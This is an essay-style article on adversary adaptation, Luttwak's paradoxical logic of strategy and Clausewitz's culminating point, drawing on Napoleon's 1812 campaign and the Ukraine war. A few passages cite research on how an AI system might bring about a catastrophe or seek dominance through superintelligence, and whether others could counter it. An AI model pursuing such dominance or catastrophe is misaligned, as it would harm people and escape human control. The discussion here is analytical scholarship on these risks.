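# Adversary Adaptation and the Paradoxical Logic of Strategy

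## What is the argument that opponents limit a clever plan?

Adversary adaptation is the change one side in a conflict makes in response to the other side's actions. Armies adapt to new weapons, and business rivals and chess players adapt to each other, as do animals and their parasites over many generations. Writers on strategy have drawn the general lesson that successful plans tend to stop working, because their success prompts the opponent to respond. Edward Luttwak (2002), in *Strategy*, takes this lesson furthest, describing a "paradoxical logic" by which a course of action in conflict tends to turn into its opposite. If the lesson holds, cleverness helps less in a conflict than it does elsewhere, though how much less is disputed.

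When nobody is trying to stop you, a good solution can keep working. An engineer who finds a stronger alloy can go on using it because the metal will not change its properties in response. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz made this distinction in the early nineteenth century in *On War*. He wrote that the mechanical arts work on inanimate matter, and the fine arts work on human minds and feelings, which are alive but yield to the artist. But a commander acts "against a living and reacting force", and Clausewitz thought that anyone who sought laws of war like the laws of dead matter was bound to go wrong.

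The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same contrast in *The Human Use of Human Beings* by describing two devils. The first is only the disorder of the world and our ignorance of it. Working out what this devil is doing may take all our effort, but it does not then change its behavior to confuse us again. The second is an opponent who wants to win, so he bluffs, hides his policy, and changes it if he sees us beginning to discover it. Wiener thought that the two call for different people. A physicist's work depends on his best moments, because one good afternoon can make up for years of failure, while a chess player's results depend on his worst, because an alert adversary is ready to use a single mistake. Wiener gave himself as an example of someone effective in science but careless at chess. Brilliance in science is therefore weak evidence that someone will succeed against an opponent.

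A puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows how an opponent changes a decision. A traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second lies under a cliff that drops rocks, and the third has cobras on it. After watching for a while, the traveller can estimate the risk at 10 per cent for the rocks and 20 per cent for the cobras, and the choice is easy. But suppose he is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer is waiting at one of the bridges on the far side. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so he might do better to risk the rocks. She can work that out too, which might lead him to choose the cobras, and then the safe bridge again. She can find any reason he finds for preferring a bridge, so he can no longer choose just by ranking the dangers of the rocks and snakes, even though those dangers haven't changed.

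### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. The planner can reach the goal only by beating a reactive opponent, that is, one who observes what is done to it and changes its behaviour in response.
2. Each success gives this opponent a motive to respond and information about how.
3. The opponent can find and field a countermeasure (a weapon, tactic or rule that cancels the particular advantage) cheaply enough or quickly enough to matter.
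4. The planner can neither foresee the countermeasure and allow for it nor prevent it.

So the advantage erodes. Someone who rejects this conclusion in a given case has to say which premise is false there, and each premise is sometimes false.

Many ambitious goals involve no opponent. A planner who wants a mathematical proof or a better battery faces only Wiener's first devil and can keep whatever progress it makes. Some opponents also can't react, because they are unconscious or tied up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) allows for these cases. Its list of what an AI system would need to bring about a catastrophe by itself separates strategic competence from capability, because solving technical problems differs from acting where others respond.

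On motive and information, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, give the claim a mathematical form. Researchers often model an AI system's surroundings as a Markov decision process. In such a model the chance of moving from one state of the world, s, to another, s′, depends only on s and on the action a that the system takes. This is written P(s′ | s, a). Once the system goes to work among people and programs that watch it and adjust, the chance depends also on its policy π, the whole rule by which it picks actions:

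P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a)

According to this argument, the harder a system exploits patterns in others' behaviour, the sooner they adapt and the patterns stop holding. Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation self-undermining. In their invented example, rival booking programs in San Francisco reserve phantom tables for their users, the restaurants' programs respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables. Trivedi and colleagues expect the effect to be small for weak systems and larger for capable ones, since deeper exploitation gives others a stronger reason to respond. If that is right, making a planner more capable does not solve the problem and may worsen it. But their case is theoretical, and they do not measure how fast others adapt to systems of different strength.

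Cost and speed are easier to put numbers on. The response lag is the time between the first use of an advantage and the arrival of an effective countermeasure. In *Too Critical to Fail*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Daniel Patt (2024) reported figures from the war in Ukraine that came from Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London. A radio lasts about three months before Russian electronic warfare forces its users to reprogram or replace it. A new weapon has about two weeks at its peak before countermeasures emerge. Excalibur, a precision artillery shell, hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent of the time six weeks later. Patt did not explain how anyone had arrived at these numbers, and they mostly concern jamming, which is probably quicker to arrange than most countermeasures.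 Other opponents are far slower. Trivedi and colleagues point out that an AI developer can make in days a change that takes an organisation months, while laws and habits may take years to catch up. Against an opponent like that, an advantage could last a long time without refuting the argument, because the countermeasure would still arrive eventually.

### One advantage, or the whole lead

If all four premises hold, each single advantage erodes. This weak conclusion does not imply the strong one that people often draw from it, that the clever side's overall lead is capped, so that past some point being even cleverer gains it nothing.

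A simple model shows why. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real conflict. An innovation yields 10 units of gain a month until the opponent counters it. The response lag is 3 months, and after that the innovation yields 2 units a month. Over a year, one innovation brings in 3 × 10 + 9 × 2 = 48 units, where it would have brought in 120 if nobody had answered it. So far the opponent has done well. But take a side that fields a new innovation every 3 months and drops the old one. It is always in the first 3 months of something, it collects 10 units every month, and it ends the year with 120. The opponent has countered, or is about to counter, every single thing it did. (If the old innovations stayed in use and went on yielding their 2 units each, the total would be 156.)

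The average monthly yield depends on how the lag, L, compares with the interval between innovations, T. The average is 2 + 8L/T when T is longer than L, and the yield stays at 10 when T is equal to L or shorter.

| New innovation | Response lag | Yield over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| One, all year | No answer comes | 120 |
| One, all year | 3 months | 48 |
| Every 6 months | 3 months | 72 |
| Every 3 months | 3 months | 120 |
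| Every 3 months | Half a month | 40 |

In the bottom row, four innovations a year against an opponent who needs two weeks to respond produce a smaller gain than one innovation a year against an opponent who needs three months. To get back to 120 units, the planner would have to field something new 24 times a year, or about every two weeks.

So the strong conclusion needs a further premise, that the clever side cannot innovate as fast as the opponent cancels its innovations. Good ideas might run short, or the opponent might get quicker with practice, but neither claim is part of the original argument, and each would need its own evidence. Patt used the short-lived weapons of Ukraine to argue for adapting faster, not to suggest that advantages are pointless, and held that the nation able to keep updating its forces "will hold a decisive advantage". In support, the testimony reports that Ukrainian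 units with their own programmers, who can rework drone software on the spot, get about 50 per cent efficiency, while units that wait for companies to make the changes struggle to reach 20 per cent. Those units may well differ in other ways, and Patt was asking Congress for software reform. Still, the figures are consistent with the faster side staying ahead even though every advantage is temporary.

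The model leaves out a good deal. The opponent only counters innovations and never makes its own, so the model cannot show the lead passing from one side to the other. Innovating uses no resources. Gains do not build on one another, as captured ground or invested money might. Perhaps the largest omission is that neither side can win the contest outright. If 25 units were enough to win, a single innovation would win in two and a half months, before any countermeasure arrived, and its later decline would not matter.

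### Adapting and anticipating

The armed pursuer at the bridges can only anticipate, because she has to choose where to wait before the fugitive crosses. If he were instead a smuggler who crossed under the cliff every Tuesday, she could adapt by looking at his footprints, and would need no theory of his reasoning. Adaptation in this sense responds to something the opponent has already done, whereas anticipation depends on working out beforehand what the opponent might do.

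Adaptation takes time, because opponents must first suffer the new weapon, then understand it well enough to devise and deploy a countermeasure. But it requires much less intelligence than prediction. An army that could never have predicted a weapon can still notice that its radios have gone dead and start trying responses. The argument therefore applies to some extent even to a planner far cleverer than its opponents, because they don't have to out-think the planner in advance as long as they survive the first attack and can see roughly what hit them.

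An opponent who anticipates the innovation can remove the lag by having a countermeasure ready on the first day, and in the model the yield is then 2 units from the start. A planner who foresees the countermeasure can also choose an advantage that is expensive to counter, or have the next innovation ready for the day the current one fails. The fourth premise denies this. Game theorists have methods for working out the best reply to an opponent's best reply, but the planner has to know what replies are open to the other side, which can be hard to learn. Trivedi and colleagues imagine an AI so powerful that it can predict every course of events except those that contain the world's response to its own arrival, for which past data offer no examples. They still think one can predict that people, institutions and other programs will respond, and broadly how, but not the details. Whether that is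 enough depends on the contest. It helps the designer of a guided shell somewhat to know that the enemy will try to jam its guidance, but it would help much more to know how and when.

The argument has come up in debates about AI because some writers expect whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two replies to that view, that countermeasures could thwart a bid for dominance and that espionage could make any lead short-lived. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI-assisted attempts to escape nuclear vulnerability would provoke concerted efforts to counter them, and that even a state without such AI would have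 many options. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the point to the battlefield.

Evidence for the weak conclusion would show how well an advantage worked before and after the opponent responded, in enough detail to attribute the decline to the countermeasure rather than to worn barrels or tired crews. The Excalibur figures roughly fit this description. The evidence should also include cases in which the opponent never responded, or did so only after decades. A weapon that loses its effectiveness in six weeks makes a better story than one that keeps working, so a collection of good stories would make the erosion of advantages look more regular than it is.

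Testing the strong conclusion requires a different measurement, the overall margin between the two sides over many rounds, in ground held, losses inflicted or games won. If the lead is capped, that margin should level off as one side becomes more capable, even while its opponent stays well behind. If a side lost each of its advantages within weeks but still pulled further ahead every year, that would be evidence against the strong conclusion but not the weak one. Excalibur's fall from 70 per cent to 6 per cent doesn't help answer this question, because the two figures leave out whatever each army fielded next.

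## Why would success in conflict bring on failure?

Luttwak, an American strategist who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department, claims that success in conflict can leave the winner worse off than before. This goes further than the simple model of innovation and response, in which a countered weapon still yielded a little, so its owner never lost by having used it. Luttwak set out the theory in 1987, in the first edition of *Strategy*, and explained it in a 2002 lecture on the revised edition by comparing war with business. A company with a good product will do better still if it works harder and sells on a bigger scale, but an army that keeps repeating a winning formula will eventually collapse, "because your very victory evokes reactions". It passes what Clausewitz called the culminating point, beyond which an attacker can no longer hold what it has gained and is vulnerable to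 a stronger counterblow. Clausewitz was writing about armies and campaigns, and Luttwak extends the idea to weapons and alliances.

Luttwak contrasts conflict with business because commerce takes place within the law. The contrast looks overdrawn, since business rivals also copy a good product and undercut its price. Two hamburger chains can do each other a lot of harm this way, but they can't burn down each other's restaurants.

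### The bad road

Silberzahn (2022) gives a version of Luttwak's best-known example in which an officer can attack along a direct road or take a detour over a steep hill. The enemy, like the pursuer at the bridges, will expect him to take the direct road. An attack over the hill would surprise the enemy and meet fewer defenders, so the hill's difficulty may make it the better route.

Luttwak objects to listing surprise as one advantage among several, next to training and equipment, as writers on war usually do. "Surprise is when the other guy is not reacting," he told his audience. While it lasts, the attacker escapes the predicament of conflict and can treat the enemy almost as an engineer treats a riverbank, so ordinary planning works again.

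The attacker loses strength by crossing the hill to gain surprise. Men tire, vehicles break down, and the heavy guns may have to stay behind. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker has 100 vehicles. All of them would arrive by the good road, where 80 defenders are waiting, which leaves a margin of 20. Only 60 would get over the hill, but they would meet 20 defenders, which leaves a margin of 40. Surprise would then be worth the loss of 40 vehicles. If the hill were so steep that only 35 got across, the margin would be 15 and the good road would be better.

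The good road would also be better if the defender had read Luttwak and moved 30 of his men from the road to the hill. The attacker's margin would then be 50 by the road and 10 by the hill. A road's being bad is therefore not a lasting reason to take it. *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of Luttwak's book in *Reason*, complained that he stopped his analysis too early, because he could have gone on to look for a pair of plans that neither general would want to change even after learning the other's.

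### From weapons to alliances

The bad road involves a single choice, but Luttwak's larger theory concerns what happens when a side keeps doing what has worked. The side gains something at first, but the opponent reacts, and each further effort gains less until the side reaches its culminating point. If it presses on, it becomes overextended, and then its position reverses.

Torpedo boats are one of his technical examples. In the 1880s a French school of naval thought, the Jeune École, hoped to wear down an enemy's economy and morale without seeking a decisive battle between fleets. According to The Naval Review's *What does the French ‘Jeune Ecole’ theory teach us*, journalists and even members of parliament took up simplistic arguments for the torpedo boat. Its appeal was that a small, cheap boat might sink a battleship. To protect their battleships, navies fitted quick-firing guns and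 built a new kind of ship to hunt the boats, the torpedo boat destroyer, from which the modern destroyer descends. The boats lost most of their promise, but the torpedo remained useful, including to the big navies, because destroyers and submarines carried it too.

Luttwak's most extreme case involves no countermeasure. He imagines an anti-tank weapon so good that nothing can defeat it. The result, he says, would be no more tanks, leaving the weapon without a purpose. But he conflates the weapon's usefulness with its owner's position. An army that has forced its enemy to give up tanks has gained a great deal, even if its missiles now go unused. To show that the owner is worse off, Luttwak would have to add that the enemy found something better than tanks to spend the money on.

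Nuclear weapons are a real case of excessive effectiveness. Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace*, another review of the book, explains that states keep them at heavy cost and benefit strategically from them only as long as nobody fires one. Even here, the benefit has changed form but not disappeared, because the weapons still deter.

Planners choosing equipment should avoid relying on one excellent design, because an enemy who has learned to counter it may be unable to counter others. In a passage that appears in Warbird Forum's *The Only War We've Got*, Luttwak warns that scientists and engineers will see little merit in paying for varied second-best equipment alongside the best, though prudence demands it.

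The technical level is the lowest of five. Luttwak places the tactical level above it, where particular units fight on particular ground, then the operational level of the larger battle, then the theatre, a whole region that an army must defend or conquer. Grand strategy is at the top and includes alliances, economies and diplomacy. He finds the paradoxical logic at every level, and success at one can be worthless at another. He points out that Hitler's army won almost every battle, but with Italy and Bulgaria as allies and the Russians and Americans as enemies, no amount of tactical skill would have been enough to win the war.

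At the top level, the reaction often comes from bystanders. Neutral states that watched the first victories calmly begin to worry that they may be next, and the defeated gain new allies. Attila is one of Luttwak's examples. The Huns had bows that pierced armour and horses that carried them quickly over great distances, and they succeeded until Attila pushed into what is now France. There he met an army of Romans and Visigoths, old enemies who were now fighting side by side. Luttwak has since applied the argument to China. According to *China and Strategic Paradox* in the Claremont Review of Books, he holds that opposition will inevitably rise to check Chinese power, and that the only serious question is how, and how effectively, it will do so.

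### A law or a tendency?

"Inevitably" is a strong word, and in the lecture Luttwak also said that a side repeating its formula will "unfailingly" reach the culminating point. In the book, he claims only a tendency to reversal, which an outside change in the participants' circumstances can outweigh. A winner can also avoid this reversal by stopping in time, which Luttwak considers one of the great challenges of statesmanship because applause is loudest just when it is time to stop. He excludes terrorism from the theory because, he argues, terrorists attack the strong while remaining weak and always fail.

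These exceptions make the theory hard to refute. If a winner collapses, that confirms the theory. If he stops and keeps his gains, he judged the culminating point well, and if he presses on and keeps winning, either he has not reached it yet or something outside intervened. For example, a questioner at the lecture suggested that the United States had stopped the 1991 war against Iraq too soon, leaving Saddam Hussein in power. Luttwak, who had been choosing bombing targets in the Pentagon at the time, replied that nobody there had objected and that they had sensed it was the moment to stop. A few minutes later he warned that Saddam, if left alone, might take revenge by blowing up a ship in an American port. One could count 1991 as a well-judged halt or a missed chance, and in the lecture Luttwak gives no way to decide except by what the people involved felt. To make the theory testable, he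 would need to say beforehand where the culminating point lies, or at least what signs mark it.

Echevarria (2010), in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, a monograph for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, challenges the exception for outside changes by re-examining the campaigns Luttwak uses as examples. In 1940 the German columns sat in huge traffic jams in the Ardennes, and the Allies failed to attack them. In 1941 Germany diverted resources from its invasion of the Soviet Union to mass murder, and made no attempt to win over Soviet peoples who might have turned against Moscow. The Red Army halted near Warsaw in 1944 because Stalin wanted the Germans to crush the Polish uprising first. Echevarria concludes that politics, which decides what a war is for, overrides any logic of strategy, and that outside factors are always at work in war, which would mean the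 exception always applies.

Luttwak has a fair answer to part of this. A tendency can be real even though other forces always act alongside it, as gravity is real though feathers drift. The traffic jams don't obviously count against him either, because an enemy who fails to attack a stalled column isn't reacting, which is what Luttwak means by surprise. But while physicists can measure gravity separately from the wind, Luttwak gives no way to separate the effect of the opponent's reaction from everything else.

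One of his own cases has this problem. Asked why the Ottomans failed to take Vienna, he called it the classic story of overshooting and said that the Tatar cavalry's horses ran out of grass in autumn. The lack of grass was not an adversary's reaction. An army can overextend itself through distance and weather alone, and we can learn nothing about adaptation from such cases.

Echevarria also denies that there is any paradox. In his view, "If you want peace, prepare for war" is only a clever way of advising a country to be strong enough to deter attack, and a general who takes a hard road to gain an advantage is accepting a risk for a reason. This seems correct, but it challenges little more than the theory's name. Echevarria himself writes that the reactions to outstanding success are "remarkably predictable" and that he would be surprised to find success consistently breeding success, which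 concedes much of what Luttwak's argument needs. Predictability also helps planners, who can prepare for the reaction.

A more damaging objection concerns how much opponents change. American officials in the years before 2010 often argued that their country's superiority in conventional war was driving its enemies to guerrilla methods and terrorism. Echevarria replies that most of these enemies had used such methods all along, for reasons of their own, and had built their organisations and traditions around them. Armies also find it hard to change. In the spring of 1951 Mao and Stalin wanted a quick, decisive campaign in Korea, but the Chinese army lacked the doctrine, training and equipment to deliver one. Echevarria grants, however, that opponents keep refining their methods and needn't change radically to find weak points. The objection therefore mainly weakens the idea that opponents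 will switch to a wholly different way of fighting, which is much harder than a smaller change such as fitting a new gun to an old battleship.

Richard Betts's article *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000) raises a broader doubt about whether strategists can know enough about causes and effects for their operations to produce the results they want. If they can't, many plans will fail without anybody countering them, and luck will account for some of the great winning streaks. If 64 commanders fought battles that were coin tosses, on average one would win his first six. His chance in the seventh would still be one half, so he may well lose at the height of his fame, and historians will mistakenly blame the loss on overreach. The best defense of Luttwak's theory is that one can often see the adversary react, as with the destroyers. Where nobody can identify a reaction, failure after success is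 weak evidence for the theory.

### Do winners provoke coalitions?

The political part of the theory is the easiest to test, because scholars of international relations have long held a version of it, called balance-of-power theory. When one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others are supposed to combine against it or build up their own strength until no one dominates. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most closely associated with this view, wrote that "hegemony leads to balance" and had done so through all the centuries we can contemplate. Yet scholars had drawn nearly all their evidence from modern Europe and the global system that grew out of it, the same history that had suggested the theory.

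In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) brought together historians and political scientists to look beyond modern Europe. Two of the eight case studies are on Rome. The others cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

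The contributors defined balancing narrowly. Forming an alliance, strengthening oneself or copying the leader's weapons and institutions counts only if the aim is to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system. A king who joins the rising empire to get the better of a local rival is doing the opposite, which political scientists call bandwagoning. The contributors then asked of each case whether a balance resulted and whether states had at least tried to produce one. They needed the second question because one power repeatedly ended up dominant. Judged by results alone, the theory would have failed, so they also checked whether states had balanced and lost.

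Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing might fail. Each threatened state would like the others to bear the burden of resistance. States may be unsure who the real threat is, so a coalition against the old empire clears the way for a new one. A rising power can buy off members of the coalition one at a time, or bribe officials inside an enemy state. Reforms that would strengthen a threatened kingdom usually hurt someone powerful within it, who blocks them. In each case, the opponents may fully understand the danger and still fail to stop it.

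The campaigns Luttwak discusses include a small counterexample to his theory of how neutrals and allies respond to success. Echevarria notes that Romania, which had fought alongside Germany, switched to the winning side late in the Second World War.

The test's eight cases all include some states that dominated others, so they are better suited to refuting a universal claim than to estimating how often coalitions succeed. They also concern states that sought to dominate a whole system, whereas Luttwak's claim covers lesser winners too. Other work supports the finding, however. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009) reviewed four books on the subject and found strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international relations. In a Duck of Minerva blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Nexon added that one could still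 defend a weak form of the theory, but only by separating the pressures on states from the outcomes that Waltz expected those pressures to produce. On this view, states may feel pressure to resist a leader, and some may do so, while the leader stays ahead.

Luttwak might answer that the empires eventually fell, but a reversal that takes centuries is of little use to the people waiting for it. Assyria fell to the Babylonians and Medes near the end of the seventh century BCE. By then it had been a great power for most of three centuries, and its ninth-century kings had little reason to regret their victories. In East Asia, a China-led order lasted through most of the six centuries that the volume covers.

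Anyone applying Luttwak's thesis to a particular conflict therefore has to specify who reacts, by what means, and when. A beaten enemy has a stronger motive than a distant neutral but may have nothing left to fight with. A new gun may cancel one weapon, while a hostile alliance can threaten everything the winner holds. The reaction also has to come before the winner has secured its gains. These details are known for the torpedo boat. Navies with large battle fleets reacted with quick-firing guns and destroyers, and they had both at sea by the mid-1890s. The forecast about China, as the Claremont Review of Books reports it, has no date and leaves open whether the opposition will work.

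## When does a winning offensive go too far?

Clausewitz tied the culminating point more closely to the battlefield than Luttwak does, and he said more about what causes it. But he never finished the theory, and he left Book VII of *On War*, on the attack, as a set of sketches. Its fourth chapter is little more than a list. According to the blog Chicago Boyz, his editors took the longer essay that closes Book VII from a folder among his papers and added it after his death.

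The list in the fourth chapter gives seven causes that weaken an attack. As Clausewitz, in *On War, vol. 3*, sets them out:

1. The attacker has to occupy the country it takes.
2. It has to guard the ground behind it to protect its supply line.
3. It loses men in battle and through sickness.
4. Its depots and reinforcements are far away.
5. It has to besiege or blockade fortresses.
6. Its efforts slacken.
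7. Its allies desert it.

Most of these causes would weaken an attacker even if the enemy did nothing new. In the later essay Clausewitz added two that are plainly reactions to the attack: other powers come to the aid of the threatened state, and the enemy fights harder. He also listed the attacker's gains. The enemy usually loses more men than the attacker, loses provinces and stores, and may lose allies or morale. The attacker's superiority can therefore grow for a time, but Clausewitz thought it usually shrinks as the advance continues.

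The attack reaches its culminating point when the attacker's remaining forces are "just sufficient to maintain a defensive, and to wait for Peace". This point depends on the attacker's overall lead at the far end of its advance, not its lead in any single weapon. An empire may be much stronger than its enemy in total and still be weaker there.

Clausewitz also wrote of a culminating point of victory, which he did not separate sharply from the culminating point of the attack. The point of the attack depends on whether the army could still hold its ground if it stopped, and an army can reach it without having won anything. The point of victory depends on how much further a winner can go while success still makes it stronger, and politics matters more to it. Clausewitz expected small allies to desert a large state when it lost, so each blow helps the winner. But when a small state is close to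 destruction, protectors are likely to appear.

### Why stopping late costs so much

Clausewitz thought the stronger counterblow familiar enough to explain in a few lines. The conquered country is in disorder, and soldiers who expected another victory suffer a serious defeat instead. They lose heart while the enemy grows bold, which adds to the losses of the retreat. The attacker may be glad to get home without losing its own territory.

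Clausewitz also held that defence is the stronger form of war, but he argued that an invader who halts deep in enemy country loses most of the advantages that make it so. An army strong enough to attack may therefore be too weak to hold what it has taken. A defender normally has the use of the ground, a theatre of war prepared in advance, the support of the people, and the benefit of waiting while the enemy hesitates. The invader keeps only the first in full. It has prepared nothing, the people are hostile, and an enemy who has lost territory is less likely to sit still. Clausewitz thought that the Austrian commander Daun, who left Frederick the Great in peace in Silesia and Saxony, would never have done so in Bohemia, which was Austrian.

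Suppose a soldier defending prepared ground at home is worth two attackers. An army of 50,000 would then be safe against 70,000. If it halted in hostile country, where each soldier is worth only 1.2 attackers, it could hold off only 60,000, and the same 70,000 would beat it.

Clausewitz's explanation for why a competent general might advance too far is partly psychological. Once a general has settled on a course, he is slow to absorb reasons for changing it, and meanwhile his army keeps moving. Clausewitz compared the attacker to a horse pulling a load uphill, which finds it easier to go on than to stop. The general also has to guess whether the enemy will collapse after the first blow or turn furious, and whether other powers will be frightened off or join in. Most generals, he thought, stop too early out of caution, while bold ones often overshoot. Several of these guesses concern how the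 opponent will react, so better maps and supply tables would only partly help.

### Napoleon in Russia

Clausewitz served with the Russian army in 1812, when Napoleon invaded. His figures for the advance cover the central army that Napoleon led towards Moscow. More than 100,000 other men guarded its flanks.

| Date in 1812 | Place | Central army |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | River Niemen, on the frontier | 301,000 |
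| 15 August | Smolensk | 182,000 |
| 7 September | Borodino, before the battle | about 130,000 |
| 14 September | Moscow | about 90,000 |
| 19 October | Leaving Moscow | about 100,000 |
| Second week of November | Smolensk again | about 40,000 |

Historians' counts for Borodino and the retreat vary, so those numbers are rough. The small rise at Moscow came from reinforcements and men who had recovered or caught up.

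By Clausewitz's count, Napoleon's army was 119,000 men smaller at Smolensk than it had been at the Niemen. It had detached 13,500 men for other duties and lost at most 10,000 in action. The other 95,000, or 80 per cent of the reduction, had fallen sick or straggled within 52 days, before any great battle. Clausewitz blamed these losses on the huge mass of troops on one road, the shortage of food, and an enemy who was retreating but not fleeing, not on the season or the state of the roads.

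Fighting caused a larger share of the losses after that. The army shrank by another 92,000 men between Smolensk and Moscow, and the battles at Smolensk and Borodino, with the smaller actions between them, probably caused about half of that loss.

The Russians were partly responsible for the men lost to sickness and straggling, as well as for the battle casualties, because their retreat did much to lengthen the march. Had they stood and fought near the frontier, Napoleon might never have marched to Smolensk. As they withdrew, they also removed or burned supplies, which made hunger worse. The losses due to distance alone are those the same army would have suffered on the same march with no enemy in front of it. Nobody can calculate that number exactly, but it would surely be large, since so many men fell out so early.

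Russian choices mattered most from September onward. Tsar Alexander did not answer Napoleon's offers of peace. Fire destroyed much of Moscow, and most historians think Russians started at least part of it. While the French waited five weeks in the city, General Kutuzov rebuilt his army to the south. When Napoleon tried to leave by a southern route through country the armies had not stripped, Kutuzov blocked him at Maloyaroslavets, and he turned back to the ruined road he had come by. He had lost more than half the men who left Moscow by the time he reached Smolensk, before the worst of the winter.

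Clausewitz treated withdrawal into the interior as a form of defence in which the attacker's own exertions do most to destroy his army. The Russians had not foreseen all this. They retreated at first largely because they were too weak to do anything else, and their generals quarrelled about it for weeks. Clausewitz remarked that the highest wisdom could not have devised a better plan than the one they followed unintentionally. They adapted as they went, and they had room to retreat while doing so.

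### Attacks that end in peace

Some attacks lead directly to peace, though Clausewitz called them rare. An attacker can grow weaker at every step and still win if the enemy gives in first. Clausewitz argued that superiority is only a means, and that it would be a mistake not to use the last of it if doing so will bring the enemy down.

By the end of November 1805, Napoleon's offensive against Austria seemed to be nearing its culminating point. He had captured an Austrian army at Ulm in October and entered Vienna in November, but he was now deep in Moravia with a long supply line behind him. More Austrian troops were on their way from Italy, and Prussia was close to joining his enemies. The Austrians and Russians could have waited, but they attacked him at Austerlitz on 2 December and lost. Austria signed a peace before the end of the month.

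In 1805 Napoleon took much the same gamble as he later took in Russia. His opponents fought when delay would have helped them, and one of them then made peace. After losing Moscow in 1812, Alexander neither fought when delay would help him nor made peace. It would have been hard to tell the two campaigns apart in advance by looking only at Napoleon's supply line.

### Forecasting the point

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 has given analysts many chances to predict a culminating point. Saradzhyan (2022), in *Has Russia Reached Its ‘Culminating Point’ in Ukraine?*, collected sixteen statements on the subject, ten of them from March. On 14 March Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, estimated that the Russians would reach it in about ten days. On 22 March Frederick Kagan of the American Enterprise Institute judged that their campaign had already culminated. He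 was right about the drive on Kyiv, since Russia began moving troops away from the city by the end of the month.

Russia then concentrated on the east, and analysts predicted culmination there too. By 20 July, when Saradzhyan published the list, Russian forces had taken nearly all the rest of the Luhansk region, and the forecasts looked poor. One of them, made by Kagan and two colleagues in late May, soon looked much better. They had written that the Russian offensive would probably culminate when the battle for Severodonetsk ended, whoever won, and that Ukraine could then counterattack. The city fell in late June. The Russian advance soon became very slow, and in September Ukraine retook most of the occupied part of the Kharkiv region.

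Later forecasts did worse. In the summer of 2024, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan argued in the Lowy Institute's *Can Ukraine Get Back on the Offensive?* that Russia could probably keep up its tempo for only another month or two, though he warned that culminating points are hard to time. Russia had by then taken about 930 square kilometres since January. It then took at least 1,103 square kilometres between 1 September and 14 November, according to *Russia has Failed to Break Ukraine* (Mappes 2025), written for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington. Mappes judged in February 2025 that Russia could not sustain its losses in the medium term, but it did so for the rest of that year. The analysis site Re: Russia estimates that Russia gained between 4,300 and 5,300 square kilometres in 2025 and had about 415,000 killed and wounded, both close to the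 previous year's figures.

Forecasters seem to have paid too much attention to Russia's losses and too little to its replacements. Clausewitz compared a conquering army to a lamp that dims as its oil sinks. Re: Russia's figures suggest that Moscow was replacing soldiers almost as fast as it lost them, with about 34,000 new contract soldiers a month against 35,000 to 36,000 casualties. Its supply lines had hardly lengthened either, because in two years of attacks it had taken at most about 2 per cent of Ukraine.

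By the autumn of 2026, Russia was recruiting too few soldiers to replace its casualties, according to ISW's assessment in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). ISW also found that Russia lost 27 square kilometres more than it gained in October, its second month of net loss. The Ukrainian General Staff put Russia's October casualties at 54,400, the highest monthly total of the war to that date. Reports disagree about November, when the changes were so small that the method of counting could determine which side appeared to advance. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, report that ISW found a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres. A Ukrainian report by Костенко (2026), *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, has Ukraine regaining 88 square kilometres and Russia suffering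 a net loss.

The newsletter Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, handles the problem better than most because it makes a claim that could be shown to be wrong. It puts the chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has culminated at 80 to 95 per cent. It had already published four conditions that would lower the estimate, such as a firm Russian presence in the town of Dobropillia, and none had occurred by 30 November. It also reports evidence against its estimate, including faster Russian gains along the main line of attack that week. The estimate covers one offensive in one region and leaves open whether Russia can start another.

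Ukraine has not so far launched a large counteroffensive. Jomini of the West thinks Ukraine's own ground operations have probably paused, and Revishvili (2026) describes the main task at present as stabilisation when introducing an interview with a Ukrainian deputy commander in *Collapse of Russia's Strategic Objectives*. Clausewitz's reasoning suggests why. He expected disaster for an invader who halts at the end of a long advance without prepared defences, but Russian troops have moved slowly and had years to fortify much of what they hold. Drones also make it hard for either side to gather a large force unseen. An offensive can evidently run out of strength without exposing the attacker to disaster.

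Analysts did best when they named a particular offensive and a sign to watch for, as Kagan and colleagues did with Severodonetsk, and badly when they predicted how long a whole state could keep fighting. People have announced Russian exhaustion in most years of this war, so if it has come in 2026, that is weak evidence that anyone knew how to predict it.

### A bad judgement or a bad goal

A much better planner could have avoided going too far in these campaigns if there was a point where the attacker could stop with what it wanted. Going past that point was a misjudgement. But if the attacker's strength was bound to run out before it reached the goal, pursuing that goal meant overreaching, however skilfully the campaign was conducted.

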